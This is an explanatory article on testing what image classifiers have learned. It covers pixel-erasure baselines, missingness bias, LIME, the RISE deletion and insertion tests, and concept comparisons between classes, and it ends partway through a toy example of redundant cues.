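# Testing what image classifiers have learned by erasing pixels and comparing concepts between classes

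## What a causal hypothesis about an image classifier says

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "timber wolf", "teapot" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) are learned from labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rules a network uses to tell a wolf from a dog. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers design the training process but almost never understand the internal steps it produces.

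Finding out what drives a classifier's predictions requires experimenting on it. A causal hypothesis about a classifier is a claim that if something had been different, the prediction would have been different. That something can be a patch of the image, a visible property such as snow or stripes, or some of the numbers the network computes while making its prediction. One family of tests erases part of an image and records how the prediction changes. Another identifies concepts inside the network that related classes share, such as stripes in tigers and zebras, and checks whether those concepts affect the prediction. Both require some knowledge of how the network turns pixels into a label.

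### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph has three intensities per pixel (red, green and blue), so the network receives a picture H pixels high and W pixels wide as an array of 3 × H × W numbers. A Stanford CS231n lecture (2025) starts with an example in which the simplest possible classifier multiplies the 3,072 numbers of a 32 by 32 pixel image by a table of weights to get ten class scores.

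Real networks take larger images and prepare them first. For ResNet-50, a standard network with about 25.6 million weights, the documentation page PyTorch's *resnet50* lists the steps. With the original set of weights, the software resizes the photograph to 256 pixels, cuts a square of 224 by 224 from the centre, and rescales the intensities to lie between 0 and 1. (From a square photograph the cut discards nearly a quarter of the area, which never reaches the network at all.) Then comes normalisation. For each colour the software subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation:

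$$x' = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = (0.485,\ 0.456,\ 0.406), \quad \sigma = (0.229,\ 0.224,\ 0.225)$$

Normalisation changes a red intensity of 0 to about −2.12 and a red intensity of 1 to about 2.25. Replacing pixels with zeros therefore turns them black if done before normalisation and dull grey if done after it.

The network then works in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are concerned with language models, but their notation fits an image network equally well:

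$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big) \quad \text{for } l = 1, \dots, L$$

The vector of numbers $a^{(l)}$ that layer $l$ computes for an image, or for one part of an image, is an activation. The last layer produces one number per class, the class score, also known as a logit. These scores can be any size and can be negative; the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* calls them unnormalised. A function named softmax turns the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

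$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Neural networks and CNN* (Desai and Li, 2025) illustrates the conversion of scores to probabilities with three classes, dog, cat and bird. Suppose their scores are 3, 1 and 0. The probability of "dog" is then about 84%. If an edit to the picture raises the bird score from 0 to 3 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probability of "dog" drops to 47%, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. An analyst needs the class scores, not just the probabilities, to tell this case from one in which the dog score fell.

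The usual list of classes is ImageNet-1k, which dates from 2012 and covers animals, plants, foods, tools and environments (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs across 1,000 classes, with one label per photograph. The classes include 120 dog breeds, so a network has to learn fine distinctions between some classes and only coarse ones between others. The labelled object fills about 36% of the picture on average, but the network is trained on the whole picture.

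Two designs of network dominate the experiments on erasing and on concepts. A convolutional network, of which ResNet-50 is one, slides small grids of weights called filters across the picture. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* derives the operation from two assumptions: a pattern such as a whisker means the same thing wherever it appears, and neighbouring pixels belong together. For a single grey image, the response of a filter $K$ at position $(i, j)$ is

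$$h_{i,j} = u + \sum_{a=-\Delta}^{\Delta}\ \sum_{b=-\Delta}^{\Delta} K_{a,b}\; x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

where $u$ is a constant and $\Delta$ sets the size of the window: $\Delta = 1$ gives a window of 3 by 3 pixels. The responses over the whole picture form a feature map, which records where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer that turns a colour image into 64 such maps needs only 1,792 learned numbers, whatever the size of the image. Early filters may respond to edges or contrasts of colour, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns.

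Each filter in a convolutional network covers only a small part of its input. The *Transformers* chapter of the MIT textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision* gives the example of a two-layer network that takes a row of inputs and has filters three inputs wide. No unit in that network connects to both the first and seventh inputs, so the network cannot compare them. Convolutional networks get around this by stacking many layers.

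The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, the unit that language models use for words and pieces of words. An image of H by W pixels yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches of P by P pixels, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches yields 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The network maps every patch to a vector, adds a vector that encodes its position, and puts one extra token in front. The tokens then pass through attention layers, where each token's new vector is a weighted sum over all the tokens, with weights that depend on the image. The final state of the extra token feeds the class scores.

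Opposite corners of a picture can thus interact from the first attention layer on. However, the network has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, and in 2020 Dosovitskiy's team needed 14 million images or more before the design matched convolutional networks. Erasing a square in the corner at first alters only nearby activations in a convolutional network, while a single layer of a vision transformer can carry the change to every token.

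### Observation and intervention

ImageNet's pictures come from Flickr and image search engines, so animals appear in the training data with whatever usually surrounds them in such pictures. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Because the fingers correlate with the label, a network that learns to detect them can score well without learning much about fish.

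*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of an existing network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers showed ten of these predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, including a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". Twelve students named the background as something the classifier might be using. After all 27 saw explanations that marked the important parts of each image, 25 named it, and the number who trusted the classifier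 fell from ten to three.

Snow and wolves always appear together in the 20 training photographs, so they can't be used to tell which of the two the classifier responds to. The 60 further photographs include some with only one of them, which reveals a pattern in the classifier's predictions. This pattern is still only observational, because snow appears along with pale light, a bright lower edge and no grass. The rule "snow (or light background at the bottom)" therefore leaves open which of these features the classifier responds to.

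In an intervention, an analyst sets part of a system to a chosen value and observes what follows. For example, the analyst could replace the snow in a photograph of a wolf with grass, leave every pixel of the wolf unchanged, and run the classifier again. If the score for "wolf" falls, the change of background caused the fall, since nothing else differs between the two runs. If the score stays the same, the correlation between wolves and snow in the training photographs is no longer a reason to think that this prediction depended on the snow. The test works only if the edit actually removes the snow. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that in a husky photograph from the LIME paper, replacing each patch of snow with its average colour leaves an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow. Classifiers suit this kind of experiment because an analyst can run the same photograph as often as needed, with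 one alteration at a time, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both the drug and the placebo on the same day.

Joshi and colleagues sort such questions using the causal ladder, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether the output "wolf" is more common when there is snow, so that $p(\text{wolf} \mid \text{snow})$ differs from $p(\text{wolf})$. The middle rung covers interventions, which Pearl writes with a "do", such as whether $p(\text{wolf} \mid do(\text{background} := \text{grass}))$ differs from $p(\text{wolf})$. The top rung covers counterfactuals, which concern one particular case, such as whether a photograph that the classifier labelled "wolf" would have received another label if the background had been grass. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the rung above, but Joshi and colleagues find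 that interpretability research often describes associations in causal terms.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The classifier relies on snow" is an ambiguous sentence. It can stand for any of these:

1. This prediction depends on this region of the image.
2. The model generally uses this property.
3. The model computes its answer through this internal feature.
4. Training produced the feature for this reason.

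A claim about a region links one place in one photograph to one output. It explains why a model made a particular decision. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this with explaining how a model solves a general class of problems, which is the question that mechanistic interpretability, the field they review, grew up around.

A claim about a property names something that a person can recognise in many pictures, such as snow, stripes or the colour of fur. Knowing which region matters to a classifier is not enough to identify the property it uses. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) examined a network that separates smiling faces from unsmiling ones. Four methods that draw heat maps, which use colour to mark the pixels that matter most, all pointed mainly to the area around the mouth. The researchers then altered the faces with a second network that generates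 realistic images. For one face on which the classifier was very uncertain, darker skin and hair led to a confident "not smiling", though Kirchler and colleagues concede that skin colour and lighting are hard to separate in such edits. More makeup pushed the output towards "smiling" with the mouth almost unchanged, and in some faces closing an open mouth barely lowered the "smiling" score. An analyst with only the heat maps would have known the region and could have made only a plausible guess about the property.

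Claims about internal features concern activations. Suppose the activations in a middle layer can be used to predict accurately whether a photograph contains snow. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, this establishes only that the layer contains information about snow. The network may not use those activations to choose the label. To test whether it does, the analyst has to set the activations to chosen values, run the rest of the computation as before, and see whether the class scores change. A change shows an effect only under the conditions of the test, and the image may also affect the label through routes the analyst did not alter.

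The claim about training concerns how the network developed the feature. *Why Should I Trust You?* notes that accidents of data collection often create correlations that classifiers pick up, and that these are very hard to spot in the raw data and the predictions. The researchers in the wolf experiment knew about the correlation because they had arranged it, but nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary network. A direct test would be to retrain the network on different photographs, with snow behind as many huskies as wolves, and check whether the feature still develops. Editing the finished network cannot test the claim directly, because it does not change how the network was trained.

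### Two arguments from tests to conclusions

An analyst who has erased a region and watched a score fall will usually want to conclude more than that the score fell. Write $z_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on image $x$, and $x_S$ for the same image after the analyst has erased region $S$, which means replacing its pixels with some baseline value, most simply zero. The erasure effect is the difference

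$$z_k(x) - z_k(x_S)$$

If the score for "wolf" is 7 on the full photograph and 4 once the snow has gone, the effect is 3. The pixel argument leads from that number to the workings of the model:

1. Erasing region S changed the score.
2. Erasing removed only the information in S.
3. What mattered in S was property F.
4. This holds beyond the chosen image.
5. So the model has a mechanism that uses F.

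The first premise is a measurement. The second requires that the network reacted only to the loss of the snow, and not to anything else, such as whatever now fills the gap. The third moves from a region of the image to a property, so that the analyst can speak of snow even though the erased pixels also contained brightness, texture and perhaps the outline of the animal's legs. The fourth extends the finding from one photograph to a population, which might be all photographs of wolves, all snowy scenes or the whole of ImageNet. The conclusion is about mechanism, the internal steps by which the network turns an image into class scores.

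The link argument begins inside the network. Its raw material is the concept vector, a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for a visual feature. Suppose that they find one such vector with photographs of tigers and another with photographs of zebras, and that the two point in nearly the same direction. For any two classes A and B, the reasoning then runs:

1. Classes A and B have similar concept vectors.
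2. The similarity reflects one feature.
3. Both scores depend on it.
4. So changing it changes the choice between A and B.

In the example, the first premise is again a measurement, the similarity between the two vectors. The second premise is an interpretation of that similarity, that tigers and zebras share a single feature in the network, perhaps stripes, and that the vectors are two estimates of it. The third premise is the causal claim that changing this feature changes both the tiger score and the zebra score. The conclusion is a prediction that strengthening or weakening the stripes inside the network will shift $z_{\text{tiger}} - z_{\text{zebra}}$, the difference whose sign determines which of the two classes scores higher.

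## Setting pixels to zero and what counts as removing them

The pixel argument rests on a measurement, that erasing region S changed the score, and on a second premise, that erasing removed only the information in S. But a network needs a number for every pixel, so the analyst has to replace the erased pixels with other values. The new score then depends on both the information removed and the values that replaced it.

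### Measuring an erasure effect

Let $m$ be a mask, an array with a 1 for every pixel in region $S$ and a 0 everywhere else. Let $b$ be an image made up of baseline values, such as a plain grey rectangle. The erased image takes its pixels from $b$ inside the region and from the photograph $x$ outside it:

$$x_S = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two arrays pixel by pixel. The erasure effect for class $k$ therefore depends on the baseline as well as the region:

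$$E_k(S,b) = z_k(x) - z_k(x_S)$$

To measure a region's effect on a class score, the analyst replaces the region's pixels with baseline values, runs the network again with nothing else changed, and subtracts the new score from the old one. The effect is positive if the score was higher with the original pixels and negative if it was higher with the baseline values.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used this idea to test whether a convolutional network located the object in a photograph or just used its surroundings. They covered one part of the photograph after another with a grey square and recorded the probability of the correct class each time. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how the square moves by a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom, and how the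 recorded changes form a heat map. For example, with a square 32 pixels wide and a step of 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image takes 169 runs. A variant from 2014 fills the square with random pixel values instead of grey.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel affected the prediction most, so the activations alone would not have identified the most important part of the image.

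Zeiler and Fergus plotted probabilities. A class's probability can change when only another class's score has changed, as in the earlier example of the dog and the bird. It can also barely change when the class's own score drops a lot. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 12 for "Pomeranian" and 2 for "tennis ball", with every other class far below. If erasing the dog's face cuts the "Pomeranian" score to 8, the probability of "Pomeranian" falls only from 99.995% to 99.8%.

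Class scores can mislead too. An edit that lowers all the scores by 3 has an erasure effect of 3 on each class but leaves the probabilities and the label unchanged. An analyst who cares about the choice between two classes should therefore also record the difference between their scores. Counting changed labels is cruder than either measure. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise how a photograph is composed, with labels such as "diagonal" and "symmetric". Experts had marked the regions that were the reason for each label. When the researchers filled those regions with the image's mean colour, the score for that label fell by 2.03 on average, but only 21% of the predictions fell below the threshold for assigning the label.

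### From single regions to rankings

Most published uses of erasing rank all the pixels by importance or test a ranking produced some other way. An attribution method is any procedure that scores each pixel or region by its importance to a prediction. Some attribution methods work by erasing parts of the image, while others use the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel's value changes slightly.

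*RISE* (2018) introduced two tests for comparing such rankings. In the deletion test, the analyst erases pixels from the most important to the least and plots the class probability as the image disappears. If the ranking is good, the curve drops early, so the area under it is small. The insertion test starts from an image with no original pixels and puts them back in the same order, and here a large area is good. If $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_d$ are the pixels in order of importance and $f$ is the probability or class score, the areas amount to

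$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x_{\{u_1,\dots,u_i\}}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(x_{\{u_{i+1},\dots,u_d\}}\big)$$

where the subscript lists the erased pixels, as before.

Both tests are still commonly used. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores attribution methods on 1,000 images by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies the tests to a model that gives written answers about images. It measures the log-likelihood of the model's own answer, rescaled using the blank and intact images as reference points.

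The two tests can favour different methods. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared methods on networks that label every pixel of a picture. They replaced the top-ranked 20% of pixels within an object with a mean value and measured the fall in the network's average probability for that object. As might be expected, the method that did best on this test uses a similar procedure, masking the squares of a grid and measuring the fall in probability. A gradient method did best on the insertion test, which Sakib and colleagues note tends to favour broader maps.

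LIME, the method behind the wolf and husky experiment, switches many regions off at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes this division as crucial to the result, because LIME can only assign importance to whole patches. LIME then makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches switched off, and records the class score for each copy. Finally, it fits a linear formula to the results:

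$$z_k \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is off. The weight $w_i$ is an estimate of how much patch $i$ adds to the score, averaged over many states of the other patches. If the network really did add up separate contributions from the patches, $w_i$ would equal the erasure effect of patch $i$.

*RISE* also contains an attribution method, which covers images with random masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, if one ignores the smooth edges of these masks, the importance of a pixel comes down to the average prediction over all the masks that leave it visible:

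$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x\odot M)\ \big|\ M_i = 1\big]$$

Multiplying the image by a mask $M$ of zeros and ones sets every hidden pixel to zero. Zero is therefore the baseline value, although the formula has no symbol for it.

### Zero is a colour

Setting pixels to zero makes them black if it is done before normalisation and grey if it is done after. For ResNet-50, that grey is the mean colour $\mu$ that normalisation subtracts, about (124, 116, 104) on a scale from 0 to 255. Two analysts can therefore both report a "zero baseline" but have run different experiments. In a study of breast scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) also normalised their images, and for "black" they used −10, a value darker than anything in their test images.

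A small example shows how much the choice matters. Take a model with two pixels and the score

$$z = 5x_1 + 1x_2, \qquad x_1 = 0.2,\quad x_2 = 0.9$$

so that $z = 1.9$. Replacing pixel $i$ with baseline value $b$ changes its contribution from $w_i x_i$ to $w_i b$, and the erasure effect is $w_i(x_i - b)$.

| Baseline value | Effect of erasing pixel 1 | Effect of erasing pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × (0.2 − 0) = 1.0 | 1 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.9 |
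| 0.5 | 5 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −1.5 | 1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.4 |

With a baseline of 0, both pixels raise the class score, and pixel 1 raises it slightly more. With a baseline of 0.5, pixel 1 lowers the score and only pixel 2 raises it. Both rows are correct for the same model and image, because each shows the pixels' effects relative to a different baseline. It would therefore be a mistake to say that pixel 1 "supports" the class without stating the baseline.

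The deletion test has the same problem. With a baseline of zero, erasing pixel 1 first lowers the score from 1.9 to 0.9 and then to 0, which gives a smaller area than erasing pixel 2 first (1.0, then 0). With a baseline of 0.5, erasing pixel 1 first raises the score to 3.4 before it falls to 3.0. Erasing pixel 2 first gives 1.5 and then 3.0, so the ranking with pixel 2 at the top now has the smaller area and does better on the test.

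Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models with any number of pixels. Under a zero baseline, the ranking with the smallest deletion area sorts the pixels by $w_i x_i$, weight times value. Pixels erased early are missing from more terms of the sum, so the largest contributions should go first. Four well-known attribution methods, including *RISE* and erasing single pixels, produce this order in a linear model. Picard and colleagues then consider a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each chosen pixel. On average the noise changes the score by $w_i/2$, whatever the pixel's value was, so the best order depends on the weights alone. Methods that use only the gradient provide exactly these weights, whereas methods that rank by $w_i x_i$ can get the order wrong. No attribution method can therefore be best for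 both baselines in general, even for a linear model.

### When the network reacts to the erased area

In a linear model, the baseline value is the only complication. Deep networks also respond to shapes and patterns, including those that erasing creates. Missingness bias is the error caused when a model responds to the erased area as well as to the loss of what was there.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels in random order, most prominent first, or least prominent first. For a ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped the tokens for the unwanted patches after the network had turned each patch into a token and added its position. The attention layers then processed only the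 remaining tokens, so this method needs no baseline value.

As the number of black patches grew, the ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". It labelled a flatworm with scattered black squares a crossword puzzle, which the squares do resemble. When Zeiler and Fergus hid the Pomeranian's face, by contrast, the new label matched something still visible in the photograph. To check how often predictions become unrelated, Jain and colleagues measured how closely the old and new labels are related in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. Its labels changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least prominent patches first, so loss of the object cannot be the main explanation. ViT-S mostly kept its label,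 and when it did switch, the new class was usually a related one (for the flatworm, "sea slug").

This comparison changes both the network and the way of erasing. Jain's team partly separated the two by painting patches black for ViT-S as well. The bias was still much smaller than in the ResNet-50, but larger than with dropped tokens. The ResNet-50 behaved much the same when the fill was the mean colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel, so black is not the only fill that causes the bias. Very large patches reduced the bias, perhaps because they leave fewer edges and look less like a grid.

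Painting over pixels can also distort a vision transformer's predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labelled "tumor". The model kept that label when only part of the relevant area was visible, but switched to "healthy" when the researchers set irrelevant patches to zero and left the tumour in view. An analyst who trusted the erasure effect would conclude that the evidence for the tumour lay in the irrelevant patches.

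Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after erasing, a measure that Jain's team introduced. If $p_k$ is the share of intact images that receive label $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of erased images that do, then

$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Suppose a model classifies 50% of scans as healthy when they are intact and 90% when random patches are missing. The result is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. Identical shares would give 0. But the formula uses only totals, so a model that wrongly switched equal numbers of scans in each direction would also get 0.

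### What this does to LIME

LIME usually switches off many patches at once, so it works with the kind of image that produces missingness bias. Jain's team ran it with 1,000 random copies per photograph and eight baseline colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1. If the choice of colour were neutral, the lists of most important patches should have been nearly identical across all eight.

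For each of the 28 pairs of colours, the researchers took the top patches from both lists and divided the number of shared patches by the number that appeared in either. For the ResNet-50, agreement was barely higher than between random lists. The lists for ViT-S with dropped tokens agreed perfectly, but only because the calculation used no colour. Perfect agreement therefore shows that the method is repeatable but does not show whether its answers are right.

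In a second experiment, the researchers removed the top patches on each of four lists and counted how often the label changed. One list came from LIME on the network itself, another from LIME on a copy of that network trained from a different random start, and a third from LIME on the other type of network. The fourth was random. On the ResNet-50, all four lists changed the label at about the same rate, including the random one. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, the network's own list changed the most labels and the copy's list came next, while the random list and the ResNet-50's list changed few. The ViT-S result is what one would expect if LIME had found patches that particular network depends on.

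### Eleven ways to fill a gap

Jain's team varied the colour and looked at one attribution method. Picard's team asked whether a change of baseline alters the verdict on which methods are best. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the exercise with different baselines. Across their experiments they used eleven:

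- single colours: zero, a random colour, the mean colour of the dataset, its median colour, or the average colour of the image at hand;
- noise, either uniform or normally distributed;
- shuffled pixels, from the whole image or from nearby;
- scrambled frequencies, which keep either the strength of the coarse and fine patterns in the image or their positions, and randomise the other.

The deletion ranking changed considerably with the baseline, for both the ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. A researcher could probably make a favourite method win by choosing the right baseline. When Picard and colleagues subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does, the ranking still depended on the baseline. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two different kinds of replacement for this reason.

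Insertion looked steadier on the ResNet-50, but Picard and colleagues found a worrying reason for this. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, because the test starts with an image that is all baseline. A method can therefore do well simply by restoring whatever makes the image resemble the training data soonest. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from steps at which the image still resembled the training data.

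Picard's team want a baseline to remove the information in the region without pushing the image out of distribution. They measured removal by how far the class scores fell as the baseline replaced more of the image. They measured distance from the training data by comparing the network's activations for the erased image with those for the most similar training image. None of the existing baselines did well on both. Those that removed information thoroughly produced strange images. Those that kept the image looking normal left information behind, as does the off-white mosaic in the *LIMEtree* example, which still looks like snow. The ResNet-50 often gave a confident label even to an image made entirely of baseline, so many supposedly empty fillings are evidence for some class.

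The breast scan study shows how this can change a conclusion. Poolpol and colleagues used a vision transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They erased patches in order of importance and compared four ways of erasing them. One of these, attention masking, excludes the chosen patches from the network's attention layers, which resembles dropping tokens. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for a random order and for Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines activations with gradients.

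| How patches are erased | Random order | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" (−10) | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| "White" (10) | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

Grad-CAM's own figure hardly changes from row to row. It appears almost worthless with "black" patches because removing patches in random order does far more damage with extreme values than with attention masking. A model that divided its confidence equally among three classes would get about 0.33, so the "black" patches seem to have ruined the predictions almost immediately, wherever they were. The model was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, so the exact figures may not carry over to a better one, but the contrast between the rows is hard to explain without missingness bias.

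### Remedies and what they cost

**Retraining with erased images.** If black patches disrupt a network's predictions because its training images had none, adding them to the training data may help. Jain's team retrained a ResNet-50 with half the patches of each image blacked out at random. Its predictions became much more stable under erasing, and removing the patches that LIME had picked for it now changed more labels than removing random ones. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, which is practical for a network of this size but not for the largest models. The bigger drawback is that the retrained network is a different model, and may rely on different parts of the image because it was trained with half of them missing. It therefore provides only indirect evidence about a network already in use, though this doesn't matter to a developer who can use the retrained network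 instead.

**Dropping tokens** removes the baseline value altogether without changing the model's weights. When Jain's team retrained ViT-S with dropped tokens, it behaved almost exactly like the original, which suggests that missing tokens had not seriously disrupted the original model. Dropping tokens is the best-supported option here for a vision transformer whose code the analyst can access. It doesn't work for ordinary convolutional networks, whose filters need a complete grid. It is also coarse, because each token corresponds to a whole patch. To erase a region with an irregular outline, Jain and colleagues dropped every token the region touched, and so removed somewhat more than they intended. Built-in support for missing inputs may not always help. Sridhar and colleagues found that it increased the bias on two medical datasets, though the data were tabular and the model was a set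 of decision trees.

**Blur and inpainting.** A softer filling keeps the image closer to the training data but leaves some of the original information in place. Jain's team blurred whole photographs and found that a person could often still tell what they showed. The ResNet-50 was still biased, though less than with plain colours. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues search for pixels that suffice to preserve a network's output. They mix the blur with a heavily distorted copy of the same image so that the remaining colours and textures are less of a clue. A filling that looks more natural to a person is not necessarily easier for a network to ignore. In *OASIC* (2026), heat maps stayed mostly on the visible parts of an object when grey shapes covered the rest, but textured coverings disturbed them more.

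Inpainting uses a second network to fill the gap with something plausible. The result can look entirely natural, which avoids the problem of strange images, but it may restore the evidence the analyst meant to remove. In Picard and colleagues' example of the husky on snow, suppose the classifier relies on the snow and the analyst erases it. The inpainting network fills the gap with more snow because that fits the rest of the winter scene. The score barely moves, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the snow played no role. If the analyst erases the dog instead, the network may fill that gap with snow as well, which adds to the evidence being tested. In another of their examples, erasing two quite different sets of pixels led to nearly the same inpainted image, and so to the same deletion score. The measured effect depends on both the classifier and the inpainting network, and it is difficult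 to separate their contributions. Inpainting is more useful when the analyst specifies the replacement, such as grass in place of snow, because the comparison is then explicit.

**A baseline built for the model.** Picard's team propose to compute, for each network, an image that contains nothing the network recognises. They start with the average strength of coarse and fine patterns in the dataset, $r$, and adjust only the positions of those patterns, $\varphi$, until the activations just before the final layer are as close to zero as possible:

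$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the patterns back into an image and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer. If those activations reach zero, the class scores contain only the constants of the final layer. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which supports the view that no single colour is neutral for all of them. In the tests by Picard and colleagues, this baseline balanced removing information with staying close to the training data better than the others did. It requires access to the network's weights and a separate calculation for each network, and the calculation may not find the best possible image. The procedure makes the complete image neutral, but an erasing experiment inserts only a piece of that image into a photograph, and the piece or its edges may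 not be neutral.

**Correcting the scores afterwards.** Sridhar and colleagues adjust the network's output and leave the image and the network unchanged. They learn a matrix $W$ and a vector $c$ so that the corrected scores $Wz + c$ for an erased image give the label that the network assigned to the intact image. This takes little compute and needs only the scores, and in their medical tests it often reduced the bias more than methods that needed more compute. With 1,000 classes, though, the correction has about a million parameters, which makes overfitting a risk. The training target is also questionable for erasing experiments, because it is the original label even when the erased patches contained the whole object. The correction could therefore remove some of the genuine effect of erasing. The analyst also ends up studying the network plus the correction.

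**Random regions of equal area.** The cheapest safeguard is a control. Alongside the region of interest, the analyst erases $n$ random regions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ of the same area with the same baseline, and reports the difference:

$$E_k(S,b) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E_k(R_j,b)$$

If the network is only reacting to a grey area, both terms include that reaction and it largely cancels. Zeiler and Fergus made this kind of comparison when they introduced the grey square. They hid the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs, and compared the changes in the activations with those from hiding random parts. At the fifth layer, the changes were more consistent across photographs for eyes and noses than for random parts, but at the seventh this difference had nearly disappeared.

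Dadras and colleagues used such a control for their composition labels, with two baselines. The fall in class score was as follows.

| Erased region | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by experts | 2.03 | 1.02 |
| Random, equal area | 0.38 | 0.16 |

About 28% of a typical random region lay inside the experts' region, so the control probably overstates the effect of irrelevant pixels, and the true contrast may be larger. Without the control, a sceptic could have attributed the whole 2.03 to the grey fill.

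A random region is a fair comparison only if the network reacts to it in the same way as to the region of interest. A single block in the centre of the picture can have the same area as a set of small scattered squares, but evidence from Jain's team suggests that the scattered squares are more likely to make the network predict "crossword". A grey fill also stands out more on white snow than on a grey road. Controls should therefore match the region in shape and, where possible, in contrast with the baseline. Even matched controls don't settle which baseline to use. In the composition experiment, the effect halved when blur replaced the mean colour, though the experts' regions still outweighed the random ones by at least five to one. This supports the claim that these regions matter more to the classifier than others of the same size, but it doesn't give a single figure for how much more.

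## Necessary pixels, sufficient pixels and duplicated evidence

Even with a good baseline and matched control regions, erasing region S shows only what S adds while everything else stays visible. If another part of the photograph contains the same evidence, erasing S may leave the classifier's output unchanged, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use S.

### Two toy classifiers

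Suppose a classifier recognises wolves from two cues, the wolf's face and the snow. A is 1 if the face is visible and 0 if the analyst has erased it, and B is defined the same way for the snow. One version of the classifier computes its "wolf" score as max(A, B), so either cue is enough. Another computes min(A, B), so it needs both. Each version predicts "wolf" when the score is above 0.5.

| Visible cues | max(A, B) | min(A, B) |
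|---|---|---|
| Face and snow | 1 | 1 |
| Snow only | 1 | 0 |
| Face only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

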